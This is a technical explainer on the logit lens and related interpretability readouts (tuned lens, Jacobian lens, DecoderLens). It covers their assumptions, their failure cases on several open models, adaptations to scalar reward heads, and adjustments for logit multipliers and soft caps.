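# The logit lens on models with non-standard output heads, byte-level models and compressed-attention models

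## How the logit lens works and what it assumes about a model

The logit lens is a method for seeing what a language model would predict if its computation stopped at an earlier layer. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, passes text through a stack of layers, and only the last layer's result goes to the component that turns it into a prediction. The logit lens applies that component to each earlier layer's result, producing a ranking of likely next words. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in a 2020 post, *interpreting GPT*, and it remains a common tool in interpretability research, which tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs.

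The logit lens is appealing partly because it takes almost no setup. It needs no training and no data beyond the prompt, because it reuses a matrix that the model already has. But it assumes that the model carries one vector per text position from layer to layer and ends with a linear map onto a vocabulary of word pieces. Many models are built differently. Some output a reward or a chess move, some predict raw bytes, and some store the information used by attention in compressed form. Whether the lens still works on these models depends on which part of the usual design they lack.

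### From text to a prediction

A decoder-only transformer, the ordinary case, processes text from left to right and predicts what comes next. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the OpenAI model on which nostalgebraist tried the lens, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. An embedding matrix assigns each token a vector, which is 1,600 numbers long in the largest GPT-2. This vector is the starting state of the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps for each position and that later components add to.

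Each layer has an attention sublayer and a feed-forward sublayer. The attention sublayer moves information between positions. Each of its several heads computes a query vector from the stream at the current position, and a key vector and a value vector from the stream at that position and at every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets. The head computes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by a matrix, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The feed-forward sublayer works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to the stream.

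Neither sublayer replaces the stream. This is the perspective that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use for their whole account of the architecture, and it turns the final state into a plain sum. Write h_0 for the embedding at some position, F_ℓ for everything that layer ℓ adds there, and h_ℓ for the stream after layer ℓ. In a model with L layers,

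h_L = h_0 + F_1 + F_2 + … + F_L

To turn h_L into a prediction, the model first applies its final norm. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. RMSNorm, the variant in Llama 2 and many later models, divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. The model then computes a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary by taking the dot product of the normalised state with that token's row of the unembedding matrix W_U. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

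Most modern models also use pre-norm, which normalises the input of every sublayer but not the stream itself. The sum above depends on this design.

### The lens and what it removes

The logit lens puts an earlier state where the last one should go:

LogitLens(h_ℓ) = W_U norm(h_ℓ)

Here "norm" is the model's own final norm, with its learned gains. At the last layer the formula returns the model's real output, which gives an easy way to test any implementation. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a paper on why instructions that forbid something can backfire, reports running this test on every prompt.

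Published formulas for the logit lens differ in whether they include the final norm. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, gives the lens as W_U h_ℓ, without the norm. Dividing a vector by a single number changes only how confident the readout looks, but the norm's learned gains and bias can change which token ranks first. A readout without them may therefore differ from what the model's own head would produce.

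The results on GPT-2 were surprisingly legible. nostalgebraist ran the 48-layer version on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and printed the top token at each layer and position. After the fragment "aut", middle layers ranked "oreceptor" first, and later ones moved to the correct "oregressive". After "175", where the text has "billion", the intermediate readout was "million" and the final prediction was a comma. The earliest layers often gave nonsense. Later layers gave words of roughly the right type, then better guesses, and the distribution was often close to the final one well before the last layer.

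There is an exact way to describe what the formula does. Zero ablation means setting a component's output to zero and running the rest of the model as usual. Suppose one does this to every sublayer after layer ℓ. In the sum, all the terms after F_ℓ vanish. The final state is then h_ℓ, and the model's own head returns W_U norm(h_ℓ), which is the logit lens. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive the method in this way for pre-norm models. (In a post-norm model, which normalises the stream after each addition, the equality fails because the normalisation steps stay behind.)

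A toy model with three tokens, a residual stream of two numbers and no norm shows the arithmetic. Its unembedding rows are A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−1, −1). The stream is (1, 0) after layer 1, and layer 2 adds (0, 2).

| State of the stream | Logits for A, B, C | Probabilities for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), after layer 1 | 1, 0, −1 | 67%, 24%, 9% |
| (1, 2), after layer 2 | 1, 2, −3 | 27%, 73%, under 1% |

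The lens reads A after layer 1, and the model outputs B. Deleting layer 2 from this model would give exactly the upper row.

Deleting a single layer usually does little damage. Belrose and colleagues replaced each of the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B (one of a family of open research models), one at a time, with a step that passes its input through unchanged. Removing the first layer did serious harm, but removing any other barely raised the prediction error. The logit lens, however, deletes all later layers together. This amounts to replacing their combined contribution with zero, which Belrose and colleagues call a somewhat arbitrary value. If the upper half of a network adds roughly the same vector on every text, training has fitted the unembedding to states that contain that vector, and the lens passes it states that lack it.

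### Direct attribution and activation patching

Because the final state is a sum and the unembedding is linear, one can also multiply each term by W_U separately. This is called direct logit attribution. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines it for a whole layer, and Ferrando and colleagues apply it to single attention heads and neurons. In the toy model, layer 2 contributes 0 to the logit of A and 2 to the logit of B. Adding the same constant to all logits leaves the softmax unchanged, so a single logit has no absolute meaning, and researchers usually compare two. Everything up to layer 1 contributes −1 to the margin of B over A, and layer 2 contributes +2, for a total of +1.

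The logit lens gives the running total of the layers' contributions to the output, while direct attribution gives each contribution separately. This correspondence is only approximate when the model's actual norm is included, because the two methods scale the states differently. Direct attribution fixes the norm's scale at the value computed from the final state, so the contributions add up to the true output. The lens rescales each layer's state by that state's own size, so the change in its output between two neighbouring layers need not equal the contribution of the layer between them.

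Both calculations analyze a run that has already finished, whereas activation patching changes the run. The experimenter runs the model on a second input, copies one activation from that run into the run on the first input, recomputes everything downstream, and measures how the output changes. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate it with the prompts "Paris is in" and "Rome is in". Copying a feed-forward output from the Paris run into the Rome run changes the prediction from "Italy" to "France". In the toy model, suppose that layer 2 adds (2, 0) on some other text. Patching that in makes the stream (3, 0) and raises the probability of A from 27% to 95%.

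Zero ablation is the same operation, except that it pastes in a vector of zeros. It is easier to run because it needs no second input, but it can push the network into states that never occur in normal use. The change in output may then reflect the unusual state more than the component's role. Later components also sometimes compensate for the missing one, so a small effect is weak evidence that the component was idle.

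Interpreting the lens as an ablation makes it a causal method only for the truncated model. In the intact model, the later sublayers take h_ℓ as input, and the readout contains no information about what they do with it.

### Why decodable information need not be used

An attention head reads from the stream through its query, key and value matrices, and a feed-forward network reads through its input matrix. The lens instead reads through W_U. A component along the unembedding row for "cat" makes the lens print "cat", whether or not any later sublayer responds to that component. A later head may also depend heavily on a direction that no row of W_U picks up. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for people outside the field, makes both points: a token that ranks first at layer 10 may disappear later, and information the model relies on may never rank high.

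The same objection applies to probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict some property of the input from hidden states. If a probe detects the grammatical gender of a noun with high accuracy, the hidden states contain that information, but Ferrando and colleagues stress that this is no evidence that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues similarly say that the lens's decoded tokens represent at most what someone could recover from an activation.

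The additivity of the stream does not reliably get around this, because later layers can remove what earlier layers wrote. Without such removal, whatever points along an unembedding row at layer 3 will still be there at the end and will affect the output directly. Removal is well documented in a small model called GELU-4L.

GELU-4L has four layers, numbered 0 to 3. Attention head 2 in layer 0 writes a vector into the residual stream that stays nearly intact until the end of layer 1 but is almost gone after the attention sublayer of layer 2. A projection ratio measures how much of the head's output remains. It is about 1 when the whole output is present in the stream and 0 when the stream is orthogonal to it. Across 300 passages from the training data, the ratio fell from about 1 to about 0 at the same place, with some variation from position to position. Six heads in layer 2 cancel most of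 the earlier head's output by writing in the opposite direction, and their combined contribution has a median ratio of −0.90.

The layer 2 heads' outputs could point opposite to the early head's output by coincidence. To test this, the experimenters subtracted the early head's output from the value inputs of the layer 2 heads and changed nothing else. The cancellation mostly stopped, which shows that the layer 2 heads were responding to the early head's output.

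Direct attribution is misleading in this model. In four deliberately chosen prompts, such as "I went to university at Michigan", which GELU-4L continues with "State", the early head appears to favour the correct next token by a wide margin. But feeding the head unrelated text of the same length doesn't change its apparent contribution, so that contribution can hardly reflect the content of the prompt. Over about 30,000 positions, the head's direct attribution has a correlation of −0.72 with that of the erasing heads' response to it, so the erasing heads mostly remove what the early head adds to a logit. The correlation with the erasing heads' entire output is much weaker, at −0.16, presumably because those heads also have other functions.

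This is one head in a tiny model, and its function is still unclear, though it resembles heads that carry positional information. But it proves that a logit lens reading can include a vector that will not reach the output. A reading taken between layers 0 and 2 of GELU-4L includes such a vector, and it can't be identified as temporary from the reading alone.

### Five assumptions

The derivation of the lens and the interpretation people give it rest on five conditions.

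1. One vector per position carries everything forward. Anything that a later layer can use must be in the residual stream, at this position or an earlier one. Ordinary attention satisfies this because it computes its keys and values from those streams. A readout at a single position still misses what other positions hold. In one of nostalgebraist's tests, a text repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", and GPT-2 correctly predicts the second "plasma", yet the word reaches the top of the readout only in the very last layers. Meanwhile, at the position of the first "plasma", the token remains strikingly well preserved through the network. Attention seems to fetch it late.

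2. All layers share the final layer's coordinates. The direction that stands for a token at the top of the network must stand for the same token lower down. Otherwise W_U is the wrong dictionary.

3. The output head is a norm followed by a linear map. Linearity is what gives each output item a fixed direction in the stream and lets direct attribution split a score into parts. One can still feed an early state to a more complicated head, but the parts no longer add up.

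4. The output items mean something to a reader. A ranking of tokens is informative because people can read tokens. Even in English this is uneven, since the tokenizer cuts many words into pieces and the lens ranks only pieces. *Semantic Gravity Wells* handles longer targets by tracking their first token.

5. The position one reads is the position that makes the prediction. In a language model every position predicts its own successor, so that the state at token i is on its way to becoming a guess about token i + 1. Any position is fair game, provided that the reader remembers the shift.

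For an ordinary language model, conditions 1, 3 and 5 hold by construction, and condition 4 holds well enough, but the architecture doesn't guarantee condition 2. As nostalgebraist pointed out in the original post, a network could compute exactly what GPT-2 computes while rotating its vectors at every layer, and the lens would then produce meaningless output.

Suppose layer 1 of the toy model leaves the stream at (0, 1) instead of (1, 0), and layer 2 adds (1, 1) instead of (0, 2). The final state is still (1, 2), so the model's output is the same. But the lens now gives B 67% after layer 1 and no longer shows a shift from A to B. Direct attribution also changes, because layer 2 now adds 1 to the logit of B instead of 2.

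The post gives two reasons why trained networks tend to keep one coordinate system anyway. Each layer adds to its input, so it can easily learn to leave that input unchanged, and the old coordinates persist by default. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, also favours many small changes over one large one. Belrose and colleagues report evidence consistent with this. In every layer of Pythia 6.9B, the layer's update pointed towards lower prediction error at least 95% of the time. The cosine similarities never exceeded 0.05 in absolute value, but they were still far larger than random vectors of the same dimension would produce. This tendency makes the lens plausible but falls well short of guaranteeing that W_U can decode layer 5's output.

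### Ordinary models on which the lens failed

The tendency was not strong enough in several models that followed GPT-2, all of them conventional in the respects that matter here. The earliest trouble came with GPT-Neo, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. In 2021 nostalgebraist found that the plain lens extracted little of use from them and tried a variant that keeps the model's last layer:

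LogitLens_ext(h_ℓ) = W_U norm(h_ℓ + F_L(h_ℓ))

The last layer may do some of the conversion into output coordinates, so running it before decoding should make the predictions more readable, but this helped only in part. Even with the last layer included, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21.

The logit lens failed in a different way on BLOOM, a multilingual open model, and OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. In more than half of their layers, the top token was often the input token the model had just received rather than a plausible continuation. In GPT-2, by contrast, the readouts stopped resembling the input after the first layer. A user therefore could not have predicted from the formula alone whether the lens would show a forming prediction or repeat the input.

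Belrose and colleagues also measured a subtler fault, which is bias. They averaged the lens's probabilities over a large body of text and compared the result with the same average for the model's final output. The two would match if the lens were an unbiased early estimate, but in GPT-Neo-2.7B they differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. On the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by 0.0068 bits, although one model is about 75 times the size of the other. The gap in GPT-Neo-2.7B undermines the reading of successive layers' predictions as gradual updates on evidence, because much of the change between layers is a correction that would occur on any text.

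The same paper points to two reasons why the coordinates differ. First, a few dimensions of the stream often have enormous variance, and these outliers appear only at some layers; in Pythia 12B, layer 4 introduces two of them. Second, apart from the outliers, the distribution of the hidden states drifts steadily with depth and often changes sharply at the final layer, the only one whose output W_U was trained to decode. In GPT-Neo, the token embeddings also share a large constant offset, so two random embeddings have a cosine similarity of about 0.93, which drops to almost zero after subtracting the mean. Decoding these raw embeddings with the same matrix returns the token with the longest vector, whatever the input. It is less certain whether the offset also explains the failures at deeper layers.

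Later models still have the drift problem. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a paper on how language models represent the choice between writing systems, applies the lens only to the last ten layers, where romanised word pieces are visible, and treats the result as a sign of what can be decoded, not as direct causal evidence. Other researchers have tried to account for the drift by training a correction for each layer (the tuned lens) or by estimating how a change at one layer affects the last (the Jacobian lens).

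If the logit lens readout of a model with a novel attention mechanism is nonsense until the final few layers, the mechanism may be responsible, but GPT-Neo-2.7B gave much the same result without one. Attributing the problem to the architecture requires either a comparison with a conventional model of similar size and training or a readout that corrects for drift.

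## Trained, gradient-based and decoder-based readouts, and how to check them

Three general methods repair the logit lens. The tuned lens trains a correction for each layer, the Jacobian lens computes one from the model's derivatives, and DecoderLens passes earlier states to an entire decoder instead of a single matrix. Researchers designed all three for models that produce text, so one mostly has to derive theoretically how they would work for a model that outputs a single number.

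### The tuned lens

The tuned lens puts a trained affine map, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector, in front of the ordinary logit lens:

TunedLens(h_ℓ) = W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Each layer has its own translator, made up of a matrix A_ℓ and a vector b_ℓ. The matrix converts the layer's coordinates into those of the final layer. The vector stands in for the average contribution of the later layers, which the logit lens sets to zero. The layers therefore don't have to share one coordinate system, but the method assumes that a single affine map per layer can relate them.

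To train the translators, Belrose and colleagues run the frozen model on ordinary text and minimise the KL divergence between the model's final distribution p and the lens's distribution q_ℓ:

loss = E[ Σ_v p(v) log( p(v) / q_ℓ(v) ) ]

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and the loss is zero only when the two distributions agree. The target is the model's own output, not the word that comes next in the text, so learning facts about language that the model lacks does not lower the translator's loss.

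The translators start as identity maps, so before training the tuned lens is identical to the logit lens. Training takes 250 steps of 262,144 tokens, about 66 million in total, and a full set of translators takes less than an hour on one machine with eight A40 GPUs. The tuned lens's predictions were much less biased than the logit lens's and closer to the final output in every model family tested. Translators trained on a base model also work fairly well on a fine-tuned version of it. Belrose and colleagues applied a set trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model derived from it, and the divergence from the final output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than with translators trained on Vicuna itself.

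The toy model with tokens A, B and C shows what a trained translator can hide. In its second version, the stream is (0, 1) after layer 1, and layer 2 adds (1, 1). If layer 2 adds that same vector on every text, a translator with the identity matrix and the constant (1, 1) reproduces the final output exactly, with B at 73%. The readout after layer 1 is then perfect by the training criterion, but only because the translator adds the same vector as layer 2.

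### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens needs no training. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from what happens when one nudges the stream slightly at layer ℓ and position t. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final state at that position and at every later position t′. For a small enough nudge the shift is linear, and the Jacobian, a matrix of partial derivatives, gives its size and direction. The lens uses the average of these matrices over source positions, target positions and prompts:

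J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_{L,t′} / ∂h_{ℓ,t} ], with t′ ≥ t

JacobianLens(h_ℓ) = W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. Computing J_ℓ requires gradients and a sample of text, by default 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens. Each sequence needs one backward pass per dimension of the residual stream, so a 4,096-dimensional stream needs 4,096 passes, though they can run in batches. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, the lens beat the other two when computed from as few as ten sequences. Once J_ℓ is computed, each reading takes one extra matrix multiplication.

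Like the tuned lens, this method does not assume shared coordinates. Its average also includes later positions, so a word can rank high because the state makes the model more likely to write it later, even if it is not a likely next token.

The Jacobian lens assumes that an averaged derivative, which describes the effect of small changes, is informative about a whole hidden state, which is not a small change. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) points out that an average of Jacobians need not resemble any of the individual Jacobians, and illustrates this with four open language models. In the paper's analysis, the lens favours directions whose effects grow or persist through the layers and stay similar across token positions and contexts. If a direction raises a word's score in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, its average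 effect on that score is zero.

A statistical argument supports the method. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution, the averaged Jacobian equals the slope of the best least-squares fit from the hidden state to the average of the final states at later positions. Ostrow and colleagues reject this as an explanation because real hidden states have heavy tails and a few very large outliers. Yan and colleagues derive an error term for non-Gaussian states and find that, in Qwen3-8B, the error grows with a layer's distance from the output. The argument is therefore weakest in the early layers, where the logit lens most needs correcting.

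Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts that require an intermediate concept absent from both the prompt and the answer. The Jacobian lens recovered these concepts more reliably than the other two on all six sets. In a prompt with the answer "red", its top tokens went from "color" to "Mars" to "red" with depth. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but fragments lower down. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network and never ranked "Mars" first. The main results come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose weights are not public, but the code is open and fitted lenses are available for open models.

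### DecoderLens

In an encoder-decoder model, the encoder processes the whole input, and the decoder then generates the output one token at a time while attending to the encoder's final states. No residual stream connects the two stacks of layers, so the decoder's unembedding was not designed for encoder states and the logit lens does not apply to them.

Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *DecoderLens*, stop the encoder at layer i and give the decoder those states instead:

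DecoderLens(x, i) = Decoder( norm( Encoder_i(x) ) )

Here x is the input text and "norm" is the encoder's final normalisation. The method needs no training, but the decoder must generate a full output for each reading, so inspecting 24 layers takes 24 generations. The method doesn't need a linear head or a readout at a single position, since the decoder attends to all encoder positions. It still needs the layers to share coordinates, because the decoder was trained to read only the top encoder layer.

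Langedijk and colleagues asked Flan-T5, an encoder-decoder model from Google, for the capitals of the 193 United Nations member states. With ordinary capitalisation, stopping at an intermediate encoder layer gave more correct answers than using the whole encoder, at all three model sizes. For Colombia, the 3-billion-parameter version answered "Bogotá" from layer 12, "Buenos Aires" from layer 19 and "bogota" from the final layer. In Whisper, a speech recognition model, stopping at any of the first seven of 24 encoder layers usually produced an empty transcript. In one example, most of the correct sentence appeared at layer 15, after several layers of fluent but unrelated text.

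The main risk is that a decoder can produce fluent text that doesn't reflect the encoder state. In a small model trained to find variable assignments that satisfy a logical formula, the decoder produced correctly formatted assignments even from random noise. A random well-formed answer is correct about 29% of the time on average, and readouts from the embedding layer and the first two layers did no better. Well-formed output from a powerful decoder is therefore evidence about the encoder state only if its accuracy beats such a baseline.

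### Heads that return one number

Trained and gradient-based readouts need little change if the head outputs a probability distribution over chess moves, bytes or game results, but they need more if it returns a single score. The KL loss can compare any two distributions over the same items, and the averaged Jacobian can map a hidden state to the end of the trunk, where the model's own head decodes it.

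Take a linear reward head, r = w_r · norm(h_L) + c, where w_r is the reward direction and c is a constant. The KL loss is useless here, because the softmax of a single score is always 1 and any two readouts would agree perfectly. Squared error is the natural replacement:

loss = E[ (r − r̂_ℓ)² ]

Here r̂_ℓ is the reward estimated from layer ℓ. If we treat r and r̂_ℓ as the means of two Gaussian distributions with equal variance, the KL divergence between the distributions is the squared difference of the means divided by twice the variance, which gives some reason to use the squared difference.

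The translator shrinks too. Leaving out the norm for a moment, the reward read from a translated state is

w_r · (A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ) + c = (A_ℓᵀ w_r) · h_ℓ + constant

Only the vector A_ℓᵀ w_r affects the result, so it can be fitted directly by linear regression of the final reward on the hidden state. With a stream of 4,096 dimensions, this means 4,097 unknowns per layer instead of nearly 17 million. There is also less training data, because a reward model usually supplies one target per text, while a language model supplies one per token. With fewer than several thousand texts and no penalty on large weights, the regression can fit its training data perfectly and still predict poorly on new texts.

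The averaged Jacobian shrinks to an averaged gradient. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), which applies the lens to vision and video models as well, writes the vector for each token as J_ℓᵀ u, where u is the token's unembedding row with the linear parts of the final norm folded in. Putting the reward direction through the same folding gives a vector u_r, and the scalar version is

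g_ℓ = E[ ∂(u_r · h_L) / ∂h_ℓ ] = J_ℓᵀ u_r

r̂_ℓ = (g_ℓ · h_ℓ) / s + c

where s is the number by which the norm divides the true final state, and c now includes any bias from the norm. Since a reward head typically reads only one position, the average should include only effects on that position. This takes a single backward pass per text instead of thousands.

Differentiating the reward with the norm included makes the lens fail at the last layer, the one place where it ought to be exact. Doubling h_L leaves norm(h_L) unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, so the gradient of the reward with respect to h_L is at right angles to h_L, and their dot product is zero on every text. Differentiating before the division and restoring s afterwards avoids this. A gradient also gives only a slope, so the readout at earlier layers may be off by a constant,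 which matters less when comparing two responses than when scoring one.

Yan and colleagues' result implies that regression and the averaged gradient would give the same vector for Gaussian states and an unnormalised linear head. Otherwise, they can differ sharply. Suppose the reward is the cube of one coordinate x. If x is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, both methods give a slope of 3. If x is 1 or −1 with equal probability, its cube equals x, so regression gives a slope of 1, but the derivative 3x² still averages 3. Regression is better for predicting the reward on texts like those in the sample, while the gradient is closer to the effect of a small intervention.

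Both scalar formulas are derived from the published text versions, and how well they work on real reward models is an open question. The library *reward-lens* (2026) cites the tuned lens as an antecedent but projects hidden states directly onto the reward direction, with no training. No squared-error translator for a reward head seems to have been published, though this is hard to confirm. The closest published method may be Gurnee and colleagues' template lens, which was made for words that span several tokens. It uses the mean hidden states before a given word and before other words to approximate the average gradient of one number, the probability that the given word comes next. They report that it sometimes jumps to the final answer in early layers, much as the tuned lens does.

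DecoderLens needs no derivation because any head can take the hidden state from an earlier layer as input. For a linear reward head, this is the logit lens with w_r in place of W_U. If the head has hidden layers of its own, DecoderLens preserves their nonlinear steps.

The Jacobian lens is attractive mainly for its rankings, the best of which reveal unexpected intermediate concepts such as "Mars". A scalar version produces a single number instead of a ranking, so it can show at most how much a state raises or lowers the reward.

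### Agreement with the final output

The logit lens's last-layer test applies to these readouts too: at the last layer, the readout should match the model's own output. A mismatch reveals a missing norm, the wrong position or an off-by-one layer index. DecoderLens passes by construction at the top encoder layer. The Jacobian lens also passes, because the derivative of the final state with respect to itself is the identity at the same position and zero at others. J_L is therefore a multiple of the identity, and the norm removes the scale factor.

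Some published versions fail the check for known reasons. Gurnee and colleagues' default lens for Sonnet 4.5 carries states only to the penultimate layer, because including the last block sometimes added noise. At the penultimate layer, its readout equals that of the plain logit lens and need not match the final prediction. *reward-lens* omits the final norm at intermediate layers, so those values are on a slightly different scale from the final reward.

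Another check is whether the readout approaches the final output smoothly as depth increases. Belrose and colleagues found that tuned lens predictions usually do. This is weak evidence for a trained readout, since training pushes each translator towards that output. A readout that fails the check is not necessarily defective. The Jacobian lens, for example, often shows intermediate concepts until the last few layers and then switches to the next token. With a scalar head, the measure should be the share of variance in the final reward that the readout explains on new texts, because always guessing the mean reward can already give a small squared error.

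### Causal tests

In 2023 Belrose and colleagues used a procedure they named causal basis extraction to test whether the model uses the directions that the tuned lens relies on. The procedure finds the direction in the residual stream whose erasure changes the lens's output most, then the most influential direction orthogonal to the first, and so on. Erasing a direction means setting the stream's component along it to its average over the data. They then erased the same directions inside the model and measured the change in its actual output.

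At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions' effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction influenced the lens without also influencing the model. Another experiment, on Pythia 160M, replaced the content of the ten most influential directions with content from another, randomly chosen text. The resulting changes in the lens and the model tended to be more similar at later layers, and were somewhat more similar for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. Both models are very small by current standards.

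Gurnee and colleagues tested the lenses more narrowly, on individual concepts. On prompts with several reasoning steps, they removed the direction that each lens assigned to the intermediate concept. Removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the logit lens's or the tuned lens's. When they swapped one concept for another, the model's answer changed to match the new concept substantially more often with the Jacobian lens's directions. This is consistent with the 2023 result, since the tuned lens may rely on directions that matter to the model overall and still locate "Mars" poorly.

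A scalar readout can be tested the same way, by erasing the component along a_ℓ (the regression vector) or g_ℓ, recording the change in reward, and comparing it with the effect of erasing random directions. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) fits a Jacobian lens on the base version of the open model Olmo-3-7B and applies it to later training stages without refitting. It treats the readouts as descriptions, not as evidence that the models use what the lens shows.

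### Frequent tokens and the GPT-2 replication

An independent replication comparing the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million) ran into the problem that a lens can score well by predicting commas. The implementation looked sound, since setting J_ℓ to the identity reproduced the logit lens exactly and a numerical check of the derivatives found a relative error below one in a million.

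The main test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's final top token on 60 new prompts. The Jacobian lens ranked it lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers of the small model. Its median rank was in the thousands at early layers, while the logit lens's stayed between 1 and 43. On the medium model, the Jacobian lens did better at one of 23 layers, by a single rank. It also did worse on the tokens one to five places ahead, although that test should have suited it better. The gap there was about 8 to 9 nats (units of log probability) at every distance on the small model, and grew from 5.0 nats at one place ahead to 7.3 at five on the medium model.

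Several changes to the procedure did not reverse the result. Fitting on 150 sequences instead of the original 30 gave nearly the same outcome. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence improved the average early-layer rank from 8,320 to 408, but this was still far behind.

Both lenses end in GPT-2's final norm and unembedding, so a given token's score includes the same bias in each lens. Across the vocabulary, this bias had a correlation of 0.656 with log token frequency. Subtracting it worsened the median rank at the lowest layer from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the Jacobian lens, out of 50,257 tokens. The logit lens still did better, but much of the apparent performance at that layer had come from the bias toward common tokens.

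In one variant, which kept only the largest 1% of the entries in J_ℓ, the Jacobian lens performed better at 7 of 11 layers, but it produced only nine distinct top tokens across all 60 prompts, all of them generic filler. The remaining entries belonged to two dimensions of GPT-2's residual stream already known for extreme values. Counting the distinct top tokens takes a minute and would reveal this kind of false success in any vocabulary readout.

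Gurnee and colleagues had already answered the replication's main test of the Jacobian lens in their paper. In their own comparison, the Jacobian lens agreed least with the model's next-token distribution, even less than the logit lens through most of the network. They call this "a feature rather than a defect", because the lens is supposed to show what a state disposes the model to say across many contexts, which can differ from what the model says next. This defence is less convincing for the test on later tokens, though the lens still averages over contexts and does not forecast one particular text.

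The replication also covers only two small models from a family on which the logit lens works unusually well, and it does not test the recovery of intermediate concepts. Gurnee and colleagues say they do not know whether smaller models have the kind of internal structure the Jacobian lens is meant to find. The results are still a good reason not to use it as a general upgrade for reading provisional predictions.

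### Readouts that do the model's work

A trained readout can combine information that the model has not yet combined. Suppose a reward model gives higher rewards to short, polite answers, and its layer 3 represents length and politeness separately. A regression from layer 3 could add the two and predict the reward well, even if the model doesn't combine them until layer 20. This would show that the reward is predictable from layer 3, but not that a provisional reward exists there.

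The tuned lens's early "red" in the Mars example may be a case of this. Gurnee and colleagues also looked at the first third of Sonnet 4.5, where the tuned lens predicts the output better than the logit lens. The translators' matrices there were close to the identity, and removing the constant vectors made the two lenses nearly identical, so the improvement came from a correction that is the same for every input.

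To check a scalar readout, one can fit the same regression to the token embeddings or to simple properties of the text, such as its length. If layer 3 predicts the reward no better than these baselines, its readout is not evidence that the model has begun to evaluate the text. If layer 3 predicts better, one still needs the causal test to show that the model uses the direction the regression found.

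## Changes between the last layer and the token scores

Many language models do more after the last layer than apply a norm and an unembedding matrix. Some rescale the token scores, some run more layers before computing them, and some keep several final vectors instead of one. The logit lens usually still has an exact form in these models. It substitutes the earlier state for the final state and runs all the model's remaining steps. Omitting a step can produce anything from a slightly wrong probability to a list of meaningless tokens.

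### Multipliers and soft caps

The mildest change is a constant s that multiplies all the logits, as in Cohere's Command R and IBM's Granite models. The lens becomes

LogitLens(h_ℓ) = s · W_U norm(h_ℓ)

Multiplying the token scores by a constant s has the same effect as a temperature of 1/s. It changes the tokens' probabilities but not their order. In the first toy model, s = 1/2 would lower B's probability after layer 2 from 73% to 59% and raise C's from under 1% to 5%. A lens that omits the constant therefore ranks tokens correctly but distorts entropies, KL divergences and rules such as "the first layer at which the top token passes 50%". Direct attributions only have to be multiplied by s.

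Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, applies a soft cap instead:

z′ = c · tanh(z / c), with c = 30

The tanh function roughly preserves small inputs and levels off at 1, so no score can exceed 30. A logit of 5 becomes 4.95, while logits of 30 and 20 become about 22.8 and 17.5. The tokens keep their order because tanh always increases, but the gap between their scores shrinks. The odds of the first token against the second are the exponential of that gap, so they fall from about 22,000 to about 214. A lens without the cap would overstate these odds by a factor of about 100.

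The cap also makes the absolute size of a logit matter, which it doesn't in an ordinary model. Logits of 10 and 0 have the same gap as logits of 30 and 20, but after the cap the odds between the first pair are still about 15,000 to 1.

Attribution should use the scores from before the cap, because direct attribution relies on linearity and tanh is not linear. Suppose two layers each contribute 15 to a logit of 30. Capping the contributions separately gives 13.9 each, or 27.7 in total, but the capped logit is 22.8, and there is no obvious way to assign the difference to the two layers.

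*Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) recommends working with the difference between two logits because it equals the difference in log-probability and is also a projection onto one direction in the residual stream. In a model that caps its logits, only the difference before the cap is that projection, and only the difference after the cap equals the difference in log-probability. A component can increase the first while decreasing the second. For example, if the logits before the cap are 30 and 20, a component that adds 1.2 to the higher one and 1 to the lower one widens the gap before the cap but reduces the odds in favor of the higher-scoring token from 214 to 182. It therefore makes sense to attribute before the cap, then check important components by patching or ablating them and measuring the real output.

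Gemma 2 also caps the attention scores inside its layers. The lens needs no adjustment for that, since the recorded hidden states already include the effect.

### Extra layers before the unembedding

BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in masked words, has a small network between its last layer and its vocabulary:

z = W_U LayerNorm( GELU(W h_L + b) ) + b_v

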